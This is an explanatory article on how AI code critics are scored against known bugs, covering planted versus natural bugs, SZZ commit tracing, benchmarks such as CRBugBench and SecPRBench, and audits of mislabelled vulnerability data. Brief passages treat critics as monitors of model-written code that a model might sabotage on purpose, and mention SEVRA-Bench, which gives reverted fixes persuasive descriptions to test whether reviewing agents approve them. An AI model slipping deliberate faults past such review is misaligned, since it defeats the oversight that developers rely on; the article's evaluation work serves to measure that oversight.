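# Naturally occurring bugs as ground truth for scoring AI code critics

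## How a code critic is scored, and where the known bugs come from

A code critic is a language model that reads a piece of code, or a change to it, and writes down what is wrong with it. Some critics see only the text of the change, while others can also use tools to search the rest of the project and run the program. The critic's output is a critique, and each separate fault it claims is a finding. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) compared five models as code critics and had each finding give a file, a range of lines, a type of fault, a severity and a description. A typical description might be "The loop stops one item early, so the program never charges the last order in the list."

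Most critics today read pull requests. A pull request is a code change that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the project. Reviewers comment on the changed lines and the author revises them, repeating until the change is fit to merge, as Khan, Wang and colleagues describe in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026). Human reviewers also consider much besides bugs, such as design, readability and whether the change solves the right problem, and a score on known bugs doesn't measure any of this.

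Language models write code faster than people can read it, so people increasingly use models to review it too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by the AI code review vendor CodeRabbit, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. At OpenAI, a critic reads every pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes that critic as one safeguard against serious faults that a model might introduce by accident or on purpose. It also calls over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird et al., 2026) found the same concern in a survey of 2,590 developers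 at one large software company, where those who used AI review reported no less trouble keeping up with pull requests. Anyone who relies on a critic to check model-written code needs to know what it misses, and measuring that requires code with known bugs.

### Recall and precision

An evaluator can run a program against tests, but not a critique, which is prose. Another method is to show people several critiques and ask which is best. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes the training of OpenAI's critic CriticGPT, lists problems with this method: style sways the raters, obscure claims are hard to check, and raters may overlook the same important fault that the critique overlooked. The study's raters agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a particular bug to look for.

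Another common method compares the critique with the comments that human reviewers left on the same pull request. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that such comments include quibbles and omit problems the reviewers missed. A critic can therefore lose marks for correctly identifying one of those missed problems.

The steadier course is to settle the answer in advance. A reference bug is a bug that the evaluator already knows about and checks the critique against. Two numbers then describe the critic. Recall is the share of bugs that the critic finds; when the count covers reference bugs alone, the exact name is known-bug recall. Precision is the share of the critic's findings that are real faults. As fractions:

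known-bug recall = reference bugs found ÷ all reference bugs

precision = findings that are real faults ÷ all findings

Many test sets attach a single reference bug to each change, and recall is then the share of changes on which the critic finds that bug. Because readers are unlikely to get through a long list of findings, evaluators often truncate the critique. CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, uses recall@k, the share of tasks in which the reference bug is among the critic's top *k* findings, ranked by the critic in order of severity.

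Suppose a pull request contains four bugs that the evaluator knows about, and a critic writes eight findings. Three findings each match a different known bug, two describe real bugs the evaluator didn't know about, and three are wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known-bug recall | 3 of 4 reference bugs | 75% |
| Apparent precision | 3 matching findings of 8 | 37.5% |
| True precision | 5 real faults of 8 | 62.5% |

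The evaluator's list yields the first two figures, but to get the third, somebody has to examine the five unmatched findings and decide which are real. Since some of them may be, apparent precision can be too low but not too high, provided the matching is sound. Known-bug recall, here 75%, can be wrong in either direction. The critic has found five of six bugs, or 83%, if the change contains only these six, but only half if it contains four more that neither the critic nor the evaluator has noticed. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present SecPRBench, a set of 265 code changes with known security flaws, and warn that findings which match no listed flaw are "not necessarily false positives". They still count these findings because a developer has to read every one.

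The gap between apparent and true precision can decide whether a critic looks worth having. Trębacz and colleagues put the value of showing a finding to a developer as

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that catching a real bug early saves three hours, checking any finding takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes one hour more. At the apparent precision of 37.5%, each finding loses half an hour on average (1.125 − 1 − 0.625), but at the true precision of 62.5%, each gains half an hour (1.875 − 1 − 0.375). An evaluator who trusts the list of known bugs would therefore switch off a critic that saves time.

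Recall has to be measured alongside precision because a critic can catch nearly every bug by objecting to nearly everything. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked twelve models to judge modules of hardware-description code as correct or buggy. GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than 2% of the buggy modules, but it also rejected 59% of the correct ones.

A critic's recall affects how likely a pull request is to be free of bugs when the critic reports none. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model that Yang and colleagues ran on the public part of CRBugBench, found 71.9% of the known bugs within its top five findings. If one pull request in five contains a bug, an idealised critic with 72% recall and no false alarms would still miss a bug in about 6.5% of the pull requests it passes without comment (0.2 × 0.28, divided by 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8). If the reference bugs were easier to find than those in daily work,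 and recall on the latter were only 36%, that share would more than double, to about 14%. The benchmark score alone would not reveal this difference, so it matters a great deal where the reference bugs came from.

### Planted bugs

Known bugs are usually planted. Someone edits a fault into working code (also called tampering), records it, and gives the altered code to the critic, which scores if one of its findings describes that fault. A program can make the edits. Kumar and colleagues wrote 13 mutation operators, small rules that, for instance, shift a count by one, remove a check for a missing value, or delete the step that cleans up user input. People can also plant bugs, and can make more deceptive ones. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and to describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also had access to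 a critic, and were to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. With either method, the evaluator knows exactly which bugs were added and can choose their number and type.

Evaluators look for alternatives to planted bugs because these may differ from the bugs that programmers and models make. On the same 42 hardware designs, twelve models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a mutation operator typically alters one visible symbol in otherwise sound code, whereas a model's own mistake sits in code that the model produced to look right throughout. Human tamperers avoid the one-symbol pattern, but McAleese and colleagues still describe human-inserted bugs as quite different in distribution from natural model errors. Editing code can also cause sudden changes of style, and *Beyond Single Bugs*, a 2025 benchmark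 that injects several security flaws into existing code, warns that a model might respond to these changes instead of the flaws.

Planting bugs doesn't guarantee a complete list of the bugs in the code either. The scoring in *Beyond Single Bugs* assumes that the code, taken from GitHub, had no flaws before the injection. If it did have one, the scoring penalizes a critic that correctly reports it, because the report counts as a false positive.

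### Where natural bugs get their labels

A natural bug is one that a person or a model introduced by accident. Nobody recorded it at the time, so the evaluator has to rely on a later event to label the code as faulty and describe the fault.

An evaluator can label bugs in a software project's history by tracing later fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. The public part of CRBugBench, which covers 98 open-source projects, gets about half of its bugs this way. The rest are bugs that a human reviewer pointed out and the code's author fixed before the merge.

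For patches written by AI agents, a failing test serves as the bug label. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known source of such tests, contains 500 real GitHub issues. As *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) explains, an agent has to write a patch that resolves the issue and passes the maintainers' hidden tests. Every patch that fails is a candidate natural bug. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) distinguishes execution-based checking, which runs the code, from execution-free checking, which does not. Test results can be used to score a critic that has only read the patch, but they often don't identify what is wrong with it.

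Ordinary model outputs may have no fix and no test, so the label comes from a person who reads the output, decides that it is faulty and writes down why. Raters did this for one of the two test sets in the CriticGPT study.

These sources differ in whose mistakes they collect. Bug-fix history contains many human errors going back years, while failed agent patches and flawed model answers contain model errors. This difference matters for oversight because a critic may be better at finding one kind of error than the other. When Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on issues already identified in OpenAI's own code, their critic had consistently higher recall on human-written code than on code from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A high score on old human bugs is therefore weak evidence of how well a critic will check model-written code, which is the code people most want checked.

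### Three questions to ask of any set

A bug label based on a failing test can be wrong, because tests can fail for other reasons. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of modules, one correct and one that failed its simulation, and on inspection found six pairs in which the "buggy" module did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the bugs that the twelve models had supposedly missed, even though the models had judged the code correctly. As critics improve, such label errors will make up a larger share of their apparent misses.

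A planted bug is usually new, but a natural bug from a public project comes with a public fix, and often a public discussion of what went wrong, all of which may have been in the critic's training data. A critic trained on this material can find the bug partly from memory, a problem evaluators call contamination. Yang and colleagues deleted the later history from each copy of a project and restricted internet access so that a critic couldn't look up the fix during the test. These measures can't remove what a model has already learned, so they also built 800 tasks from a company's private code.

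Each source of labels misses some bugs. Bug-fix history contains only the bugs that somebody ran into and bothered to repair, tests expose only the behaviour they exercise, and human judges record only what they can see. McAleese and colleagues note that the natural bugs in their data were typically easier for people to spot than the planted ones, since a person had already caught each of them once. These gaps also make improvement harder to measure. Trębacz and colleagues gave their critic increasing amounts of computation per review and tracked how many known issues it recovered, but they could not use their test set to judge whether its new findings were correct, so somebody had to check those by hand.

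## Turning past bug fixes into review tasks

Once an evaluator has traced a fix back to the change that introduced the bug, a critic can review that older change as if a developer had just submitted it. Turning a fix into a review task of this kind takes seven steps:

1. Find a fix, for instance by searching merged pull requests for words such as "fix" or for links to bug reports.
2. Confirm that it repaired a real bug, because developers also use the word for tidying, documentation and new features.
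3. Trace the bug-introducing change.
4. Rebuild the repository (the project's complete set of files) as it stood when that change came up for review.
5. Remove all later history, which contains the fix.
6. Write the reference description, a short account of the bug against which to check the critique.
7. Validate the task, either by running the code or by having people inspect it.

Tracing causes the most trouble, because few fixes record which earlier change made them necessary.

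### Tracing a bug to its origin

Developers save their work as commits, each a set of edits with a short message. The standard way to find the commit that introduced a bug is SZZ, an algorithm that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. As *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes, SZZ first finds fixes by matching commits to bug reports. It then looks up the last earlier commit to change each line that a fix removed or altered, which the version-control program Git can do with `git blame`. Finally, it discards commits that could not have caused the bug, such as most of those made after somebody reported it. The method rests on the assumption that the lines a fix removes are the lines that introduced the bug.

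Take an invented online shop that charges 5 dollars for shipping on orders under 50 dollars and ships everything else free. A customer complains about paying for shipping on an order of exactly 50 dollars. A developer makes the following fix, where a minus marks a removed line and a plus an added one:

```
  def shipping(order):
-     if order.total > 50:
+     if order.total >= 50:
          return 0
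      return 5
```

SZZ looks up the one removed line. Suppose it came from commit A, "Charge shipping on orders under 50 dollars", and nobody had touched it since. SZZ then correctly identifies commit A as the source of the bug.

Now suppose that commit A wrote `order.amount` and a later commit B renamed it to `order.total` throughout the program. Commit B is a refactoring, a change that rewrites code without altering what it does, but SZZ identifies it as the source of the bug because it was the last commit to touch the faulty line. An evaluator who trusts this result will show the critic a harmless renaming and expect it to report a problem with shipping charges. A critic that correctly reports no bug in the renaming will be scored as having missed one.

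SZZ also fails when a fix only adds lines. If the developer had forgotten in commit A that gift cards need no shipping, the fix would add a check and remove nothing, so SZZ would have no line to look up. Lyu and colleagues found that more than 17% of bug fixes in the Linux kernel can't be traced with SZZ, mostly for this reason, and that over 13% of bug-introducing commits there share no files with the fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant in a way that required a unit conversion in every file that used it, but missed one file. The later fix changed that file, whose history doesn't contain the mistake.

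Researchers have spent two decades refining SZZ. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes variants that ignore edits to comments and layout, merges between branches, or refactorings. These filters have not helped much. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) compared methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the precision and recall of the commits a method names. On a sample of 200 kernel fixes, the original SZZ had an F1 of 0.54 and a precision of 0.49, so about half of the commits it named were wrong. A variant that filters out refactorings scored 0.50 on the same sample. On 75 fixes from Java projects, it scored 0.42 and the original scored 0.57.

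One problem with filtering out refactorings is that they can cause bugs. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) reports a manual check of 384 commits that contained refactorings and that SZZ had flagged as bug-introducing. In 147 commits, the refactoring had led to the later fix. In the other 237, the check found no evidence against the refactoring, but 74 of these commits had still introduced the bug in other lines. SZZ had therefore flagged the right commit in 221 of the 384 cases.

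Language models trace bugs better than earlier methods. Risse and Böhme gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the past changes to every file that a fix had touched, and asked it to pick the one that introduced the bug. This raised F1 on the kernel data to 0.81, from 0.64 for the best earlier method. The agent turned each fix into a few short search strings, searched the candidates for them and read the matches. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) let Claude Code search the whole repository, so it could also find bug-introducing changes in files that the fix never touched. On 79 Java fixes it scored 0.771, against 0.696 for Risse and Böhme's method. Its score rose to 0.938 after Kondo and colleagues repaired errors and ambiguities in the dataset. In about 80% of runs, it read lists of commits before looking at the code of any of them. In the shop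 example, the message of commit A would stand out in such a list, however the line had changed since.

A fix's commit message can also reveal which commit introduced the bug. The fixes in this test came from a dataset that Rosa and colleagues built from messages in which developers named the bug-introducing commit. Earlier studies hid the commit's identifier, but Kondo and colleagues found other clues in 32 of the 79 messages, such as a description of the feature the commit had added, and edited these clues out.

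Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it remains uncertain even with agents. In tests of *AgentSZZ* (2026), another agent-based method, most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong commit among several plausible ones.

### How CRBugBench filters its bugs

An evaluator who wants a thousand good tasks can discard any fix if the origin of the bug is in doubt. Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University took this approach in October 2026 for CRBugBench. They collected two kinds of bug from 106 popular, actively maintained GitHub projects in five programming languages.

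For bugs that developers found after the merge, the filtering went as follows:

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a fix-related word in the title or label | 195,075 |
| Those that close a bug report or similar issue with a description of at least 80 characters | 57,725 |
| A sample of 200 per project, minus those that a language model judged not to be bug fixes | 10,784 |
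| Those that SZZ could trace to an earlier pull request | 8,846 |
| The 12 clearest traces in each project | 1,168 |
| Those where a language model agreed that the traced lines had introduced the bug | 736 |
| Those with a clear description of faulty behaviour that matches the fix | 689 |

If the repaired lines led back to several pull requests, Yang and colleagues picked the one responsible for most of them, and they counted a trace as clear when that share was large. This ranking can't catch the error in the shop example, where the renaming accounts for the only repaired line and so gets a share of 100%. A later check by a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, is meant to catch it. The model rejected 432 of the 1,168 traces (37%), even though these were the clearest that SZZ had produced. A benchmark that used SZZ without such a check could contain many tasks in which the critic reviews the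 wrong change.

Bugs caught before the merge need no tracing, because the reviewer's comment is already attached to the faulty pull request. Yang and colleagues started with 304,601 reviewed pull requests containing about 1.4 million discussion threads. They dropped comments by bots and by the code's own author, very short comments, and comments that the author had rejected. From the remaining 472,039 threads they sampled up to 90 per project, spread evenly over its history, which gave 8,639. A language model then removed remarks on style, naming, tests and the like, leaving 865 bugs. Most of the drop from 304,601 pull requests to 865 bugs is due to sampling, so it is weak evidence of how rare bugs are. The language model's filtering is better evidence, because it kept only one in ten of the sampled threads as bugs.

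The critic reviews a different version of the code depending on when the bug was found. If it was found after the merge, the critic reviews the final version of the pull request. If a reviewer caught it earlier, the final version no longer contains it, so the critic reviews the version the reviewer commented on. The critic also gets the pull request's title and description and the project's earlier history, but is not told that there is a bug. Yang and colleagues discarded tasks whose environment failed to build and sampled 500 for each kind of bug, which gave 1,000 public tasks.

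To check the result, they inspected 40 randomly chosen bugs and judged 37 of them valid (92.5%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80.1% to 97.4%, so about 26 to 199 of the 1,000 tasks may be faulty. A bug counted as valid if it was a concrete defect that a reviewer could detect from the available context. A bug that predated the traced pull request could meet both conditions, so the check is only weak evidence that the bugs were traced to the right pull requests.

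SZZ starts from the lines a fix removed or altered, so the half of CRBugBench that came from later fixes can't include bugs whose fixes only added lines. Many of these bugs are omissions, like the forgotten gift cards, and a critic can only notice an omission by working out what the code ought to contain. This restriction doesn't apply to bugs that reviewers caught before the merge.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench* from SWE-bench, whose GitHub issues already come with verified fixes. They ran `git blame` on the lines each fix removed to find the pull requests those lines came from. If there was more than one, they discarded the case, because they reasoned that no single review could have caught the bug. A language model then filtered out bugs that a reviewer could not reasonably have detected, and the paraphrased issue text became the reference description. This produced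 584 tasks, and a smaller set of 174 that the team also verified by hand. However, requiring a single pull request doesn't protect against refactorings. In the shop example, the fix removes only one line, which traces back to one pull request, so the case would be kept with the harmless renaming as the change to review.

### Checking the origin by running the code

If a bug is reproducible, an evaluator can run the program as it was before and after a suspect change to test whether that change introduced the bug. Yang and colleagues at the University of Illinois did this for the security flaws in SecPRBench, also from October 2026. They gathered more than 7,000 security records, including some duplicates, from nine widely used projects, among them the browser Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. They narrowed these to 768 candidates and then to 265 cases. The fixes date from January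 2025 to June 2026, and no change is larger than 30 files or 2,000 lines. For each case, a language-model agent started from the fix and searched backwards for the change that probably introduced the bug, but the team accepted its answer only after validation.

The main validation uses a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw, such as a malformed file that makes the program read beyond the end of its memory. The team reused a public one where possible and otherwise had a tool generate it. They then ran the same input, unchanged, on three versions of the program:

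| Version | Required result |
|---|---|
| Parent: the code just before the change | No failure |
| Introducing version: the code with the change | Failure |
| Repaired version: the code with the change and its later fix | No failure |

In the shop example, the input would be an order of exactly 50 dollars. The parent version of commit B, the renaming, already charges for shipping on this order, so it fails and commit B is ruled out. Commit A passes because all orders shipped free before it, this order wrongly costs 5 dollars to ship after it, and the fix makes the order ship free again.

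The failure also has to come from the known flaw. For memory errors, the team required a report from a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory access in a running program, and the report had to match the flaw's known cause. Unrelated crashes, timeouts and failed builds did not count. Of the 265 cases, 217 passed mechanical checks, which nearly always included this three-way run.

The other 48 cases went to human adjudicators for various reasons. In one Firefox flaw, two parts of the program could access the same text at the same time, but a test that ran the relevant code produced no error. The adjudicators instead compared the original code with the fix and saw that the original lacked the necessary synchronisation. Another seven cases are failed repairs, where the flaw existed both before and after the change under review. In the database program SQLite, for example, a developer tried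 to stop an illegal read by checking for 30 bytes of data where the program needed 46. SecPRBench keeps such cases only if the source code links the remaining flaw to the attempted repair, because only then should a reviewer of that repair have caught it.

A three-way run identifies the change that made the failure possible, which may differ from the change that contained the mistake. If somebody wrote a faulty function years ago and a new feature lets outside input reach it for the first time, the run will identify the new feature. *AgentSZZ* suggests running code to distinguish commits that introduce a fault from those that merely expose it, but a three-way run would not separate the two. That seems acceptable for scoring a critic, since a review of the new feature was the last chance to stop the failure before it reached users.

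The run also doesn't validate the reference description. A language model wrote most of the descriptions in SecPRBench from the public security record, the fix and the surrounding code, and the team did not check every one by hand. This is still more careful than using the bug report itself, which usually describes what a user saw. If a customer reports a surprise charge of 5 dollars and a good critique identifies a comparison that leaves out orders of exactly 50, the scorer has to recognise that these are the same bug.

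For each flaw, SecPRBench also includes a fixed companion, which is the same code change with the later repair added. The critic reviews the companion as a separate task and should not report the flaw. A repair written for newer code may not fit the older version, in which case a language model adapts it. The companion is a control for that flaw only, and the change may still contain other bugs.

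This kind of validation requires old versions that still build and a failure that an input can trigger on demand. Memory errors in C and C++ programs suit it well. A confusing error message or a slow page would be much harder to test this way. CRBugBench, which includes usability bugs, relies instead on language models and a small human sample. The origin of a typical SecPRBench case is therefore more certain, but its cases all concern security and come from nine projects.

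### What to show the critic

Both benchmarks show the critic the real historical change. Many others avoid the trouble of tracing by running the fix in reverse. They take the repaired code, undo the fix, and present the result as a new pull request. According to the SecPRBench paper, most of the faulty pull requests in earlier benchmarks for security review come from reverting a later fix or applying only part of it. For the shop, the critic would see this:

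```
  def shipping(order):
-     if order.total >= 50:
+     if order.total > 50:
          return 0
      return 5
```

This task is much easier because the diff (the list of changed lines) contains only the faulty line and the correct line it replaced. The critic doesn't have to search for the bug and can see the correct code next to it, so it only has to decide whether the replacement was a good idea.

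In the real change, the same line would sit among the other code that the developer wrote that day. The median faulty change in SecPRBench alters 173 lines in four files, and the median change in CRBugBench alters 189 lines, most of them irrelevant to the bug. The CRBugBench study found that bugs in larger diffs had lower odds of being detected, after adjustment for other features of the change, so size appears to matter. Reversing a fix that mostly adds code exposes the bug just as clearly. Undoing the gift card fix, for example, produces a pull request that deletes a check for gift cards, and a deleted check is much easier to notice than one that nobody ever wrote.

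Reversed fixes need no tracing, so they avoid the errors of SZZ, and the evaluator can use recent code that still builds. They also suit the study of sabotage, because an attacker might well try to reintroduce an old flaw. SEVRA-Bench, a benchmark of about 1,000 pull requests, gives reversed fixes persuasive descriptions to test whether reviewing agents will approve them. But for measuring how well a critic catches honest mistakes, a reversed fix is closer to a planted bug than to a natural one. The original fault was accidental, but no developer submitted the reversed change, and the evaluator has to make up its description.

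Older datasets often go further and show the critic a single function without the surrounding project, asking only whether it is vulnerable. Each test takes little compute, and a yes or no is easy to score. But many functions are neither safe nor unsafe by themselves. The shop's function doesn't show that an order of exactly 50 dollars should ship free. That rule is in the description of commit A, which the critic never sees. The SecPRBench paper cites the same objection from security research, where a function's safety usually depends on how the rest of the program calls it. It also cites evidence that models often reach the right label for the wrong reason.

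| | Real introducing change | Reversed fix | Isolated function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing needed | Yes | No | No, if taken from the fix |
| Code around the bug | Everything else in the original change | Only what the fix touched | One function |
| Description of the change | The developer's own | Invented | None |
| Main risk to the score | Wrong change blamed | Bug too easy to find | Bug impossible to judge |

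### Labels that developers wrote themselves

Evaluators can also use reviewers' past comments as labels, which doesn't limit the set to bugs. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built *SWR-Bench* from pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A first round of filtering left 21,350. A language model read the whole discussion of each one and listed the changes that reviewers had asked for. It did this three times, and Zeng and colleagues kept only the pull requests on which all three lists agreed. After more filtering and manual checks, the benchmark contains 500 "changed" pull requests, where reviewers had asked for something substantial, and 500 "clean" ones, where they had not.

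Two people checked each pull request independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 66 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect. Zeng and colleagues call this substantial, but it also means that trained annotators who had the full discussion fairly often disagreed about what the reviewers had wanted. They resolved these disagreements by talking them through. A separate figure of about 90% describes how often an automated judge agreed with people when scoring critiques. Only 31.8% of the requested changes concern how the program behaves. The rest concern things like structure and maintainability, so a critic that finds every bug and nothing else would get a low score on SWR-Bench.

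The clean half is useful for measuring false alarms, because Zeng and colleagues count any complaint about a clean pull request as a false positive. To make this fairer, they used SZZ to find and remove pull requests that had passed review but needed a fix later. However, if a later fix only added lines, SZZ can't connect it to the original pull request. That pull request stays in the clean half with its bug, and a critic that spots the bug is given a false positive. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SZZ can miss such bugs.

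Since October 2013, Linux kernel developers have marked bug fixes with "Fixes:" followed by the identifier and title of the commit that introduced the bug, which removes most of the need for tracing. Other developers check this tag when they review the fix. Lyu and colleagues counted 76,046 pairs of a fix and the commit it names, and the kernel has gained 11,000 to 13,000 tagged commits a year since 2019. The tags come from people who know the code, and they cover cases that SZZ can't trace, including fixes that only add lines and fixes in a different file from the original mistake.

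Roman Gushchin, a kernel developer at Google, used these tags to test Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the kernel. Gushchin (2026) reports in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that, with the Gemini 3.1 Pro model, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs in a set of 1,000 recent cases, up from the low 30s a couple of months before. Gushchin did not filter the set, so it includes tricky build failures and performance problems that are very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code, and no critic could be expected to reach 100%. Pereira and colleagues used a language model to remove undetectable bugs from CR-Bench. That makes a perfect score more attainable, but the model may also have removed bugs that are merely hard for language models, which would inflate the score of every critic tested on the rest. Recall figures from filtered and unfiltered sets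 therefore can't be compared directly.

Gushchin points out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs. On this basis, the documentation for the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, which gives the result as 53.6%, describes Sashiko as "in some sense" already above the human level. The comparison is unfair to the humans because a "Fixes:" tag refers to a commit already accepted into the kernel. The set therefore leaves out every bug that reviewers caught in time, and they would score zero on it however good they were. CRBugBench mixes bugs caught before and after the merge in equal numbers, which gives human reviewers a score of 50%, but that score also results from how the bugs were sampled.

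The tags can't be used to measure false alarms, because they only identify commits that turned out to be faulty. The Sashiko documentation estimates from limited manual checks that the false positive rate is well within 20%, with most false positives in a grey area. In the announcement, Gushchin asks other kernel developers for better benchmarks and suggests starting with a vetted set of fault-free commits.

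## How often bug-fix labels are wrong, and what that does to a score

A bug fix is good evidence that the code contained a fault, but weaker evidence of where the fault was. Detailed measurements of label error come from the older datasets of single functions. Researchers built these datasets to train and test detectors, which are models that only classify whether a function is vulnerable (contains a security flaw). They collected commits that fixed security flaws and labelled the pre-fix version of every function changed in those commits as vulnerable. Most of the errors come from this rule.

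### How a fix can mislabel code

Suppose that customers of the invented online shop can read one another's receipts by entering a different receipt number. A developer repairs this in a single commit:

```
- def get_receipt(number):
+ def get_receipt(number, customer):
      receipt = load(number)
+     if receipt.owner != customer:
+         raise AccessDenied
      return receipt

  def receipt_page(request):
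-     receipt = get_receipt(request.number)
+     receipt = get_receipt(request.number, request.customer)
      return show(receipt)

  def add_tax(price):
-     return price*1.2
+     return price * 1.2
```

The rule labels three functions in this commit as vulnerable. The label on `add_tax` is wrong, since the developer only tidied its spacing. In *DiverseVul*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) checked 50 labels from their own dataset and found that 2 came from whitespace changes like this one.

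The developer changed `receipt_page` only because `get_receipt` now needs the requesting user's identity. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) attributes 38% to 66% of the wrong labels in three datasets to edits of this kind. A typical case is the repair of a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The repair may add a size limit to one function and to every call of that function, so all the callers get the bug label too.

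One could also argue that the fault was in `receipt_page`, which showed a receipt without checking whose it was. If the developer had put the check there and left `get_receipt` alone, the rule would have labelled `receipt_page` vulnerable and `get_receipt` safe, even though the original code was the same. Some flaws arise only from how two or more functions interact, so no single function shows the problem.

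Finally, the commit may not repair a flaw. A commit titled "Advertise memory cards" might change `banner = "Free delivery"` to `banner = "Free memory card"`, and a search for "memory" would mislabel it as a fix for a memory error. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found many such errors in D2A, a dataset whose labels come from a warning tool and an automatic search for fixes.

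*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) traces a case in the compression library zstd, where one fix changed four functions. BigVul, a popular dataset of flaws from public security records, labels all four "vulnerable", but only one could write past the end of its buffer. In the other three, the developer had only added debug logging.

### What the audits found

Several teams checked these labels by hand in 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues sampled 50 functions from DiverseVul and another 50 from BigVul, CrossVul and CVEFixes combined. Croft and colleagues sampled 70 functions from each of their datasets, and Risse and colleagues sampled 100 from each of theirs. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, sampled 50 functions from each dataset and judged the labels by majority vote among three annotators. The table gives the share of "vulnerable"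 labels that each team judged correct.

| Dataset | Chen and colleagues | Croft and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 54% | | 39% |
| CrossVul | 48% | | | |
| CVEFixes | 52% | | | |
| DiverseVul | 60% | | | 65% |
| Devign | | 80% | 24% | 47% |
| D2A | | 29% | | |

Later work often repeats the 25% figure for BigVul, but the percentages Chen and colleagues report are consistent with a sample of only 32 functions. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 42%.

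The figures for Devign, which contains functions from the video tool FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU, are too far apart for sampling error to explain. Part of the gap comes from different standards. Croft and colleagues accepted the label on a function that calls a vulnerable one, and counted doubtful labels as correct. Ding and colleagues rejected the labels on callers and on functions that contained only part of a flaw.

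A larger part seems to come from disagreement over which commits were security fixes. Croft and colleagues judged 5 of the 70 Devign labels they checked to be wrong because the commit was not a security fix, while Risse and colleagues judged 27 of 100 to be wrong for that reason. Ding and colleagues also concluded that many of the commits fixed no security flaw, even though Devign's builders had reviewed them by hand. Croft and colleagues state that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable. This rules out another explanation, suggested by Risse and colleagues, that the Croft sample also included functions labelled safe, whose labels are more often right. The dispute matters less to an evaluator who wants bugs of every kind, since a commit that repairs an ordinary crash is still a bug fix.

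Zhang and Chen's October 2026 audit checked labels by running the code. For all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and a newer dataset, PrimeVul, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 rebuilt old versions of the program and tried to trigger the flaw before and after the fix. After a manual review of a sample, the audit confirmed 57.2% of the labels, overturned 19.0% and left 22.3% undecided, and 1.5% gave no usable result. Two reviewers who didn't know the agent's decisions agreed with at least 90% of the decisions they checked in every group.

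About three quarters of the labels the audit could decide were therefore correct, which is better than most of the manual audits suggest. One reason is that the audit confirmed a label if the function had any real defect, even one unrelated to the reported flaw. The agent disagreed with Risse and colleagues on 21 BigVul functions, and it confirmed the labels on 17 that they had judged safe. Accepting any defect suits a detector that only answers yes or no, but a critic has to describe the fault. A critic that correctly describes a flaw in the function can still be marked wrong if the reference describes a different one.

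Even a description of the right flaw may give the wrong type. The public record for the zstd flaw classifies it as a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, but the run revealed a missing size check. An evaluator who relied on the recorded type would reject a critique that correctly reported the missing check. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic auditor to compare recorded types with the code for 15,556 flaws in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue. Only 49.7% matched exactly. The auditor was right on 85 of 100 hand-checked cases. Even if the NVD had been right every time the auditor was wrong, the share of exact matches would rise only to about 65%.

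### Cleaner labels and what they leave out

BigVul and Devign dominated research on detectors until recently. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found each of the two in 36. By 2026, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, were calling PrimeVul the de facto benchmark for finding security flaws with language models. The older data lives on inside newer sets. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by merging BigVul, CrossVul, CVEFixes and DiverseVul, and then kept a function as vulnerable only if it met at least one of two conditions:

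- It is the only function that the security fix changed.
- The NVD description mentions the function by name, or mentions its file and the fix changed no other function in that file.

In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the single-function rule and 92% of those from the NVD rule were correct. The fix for the shop's receipts changes three functions, so it fails the single-function rule. `get_receipt` would be included only if a public description of the flaw specifically identified it. Otherwise, the whole commit would be discarded.

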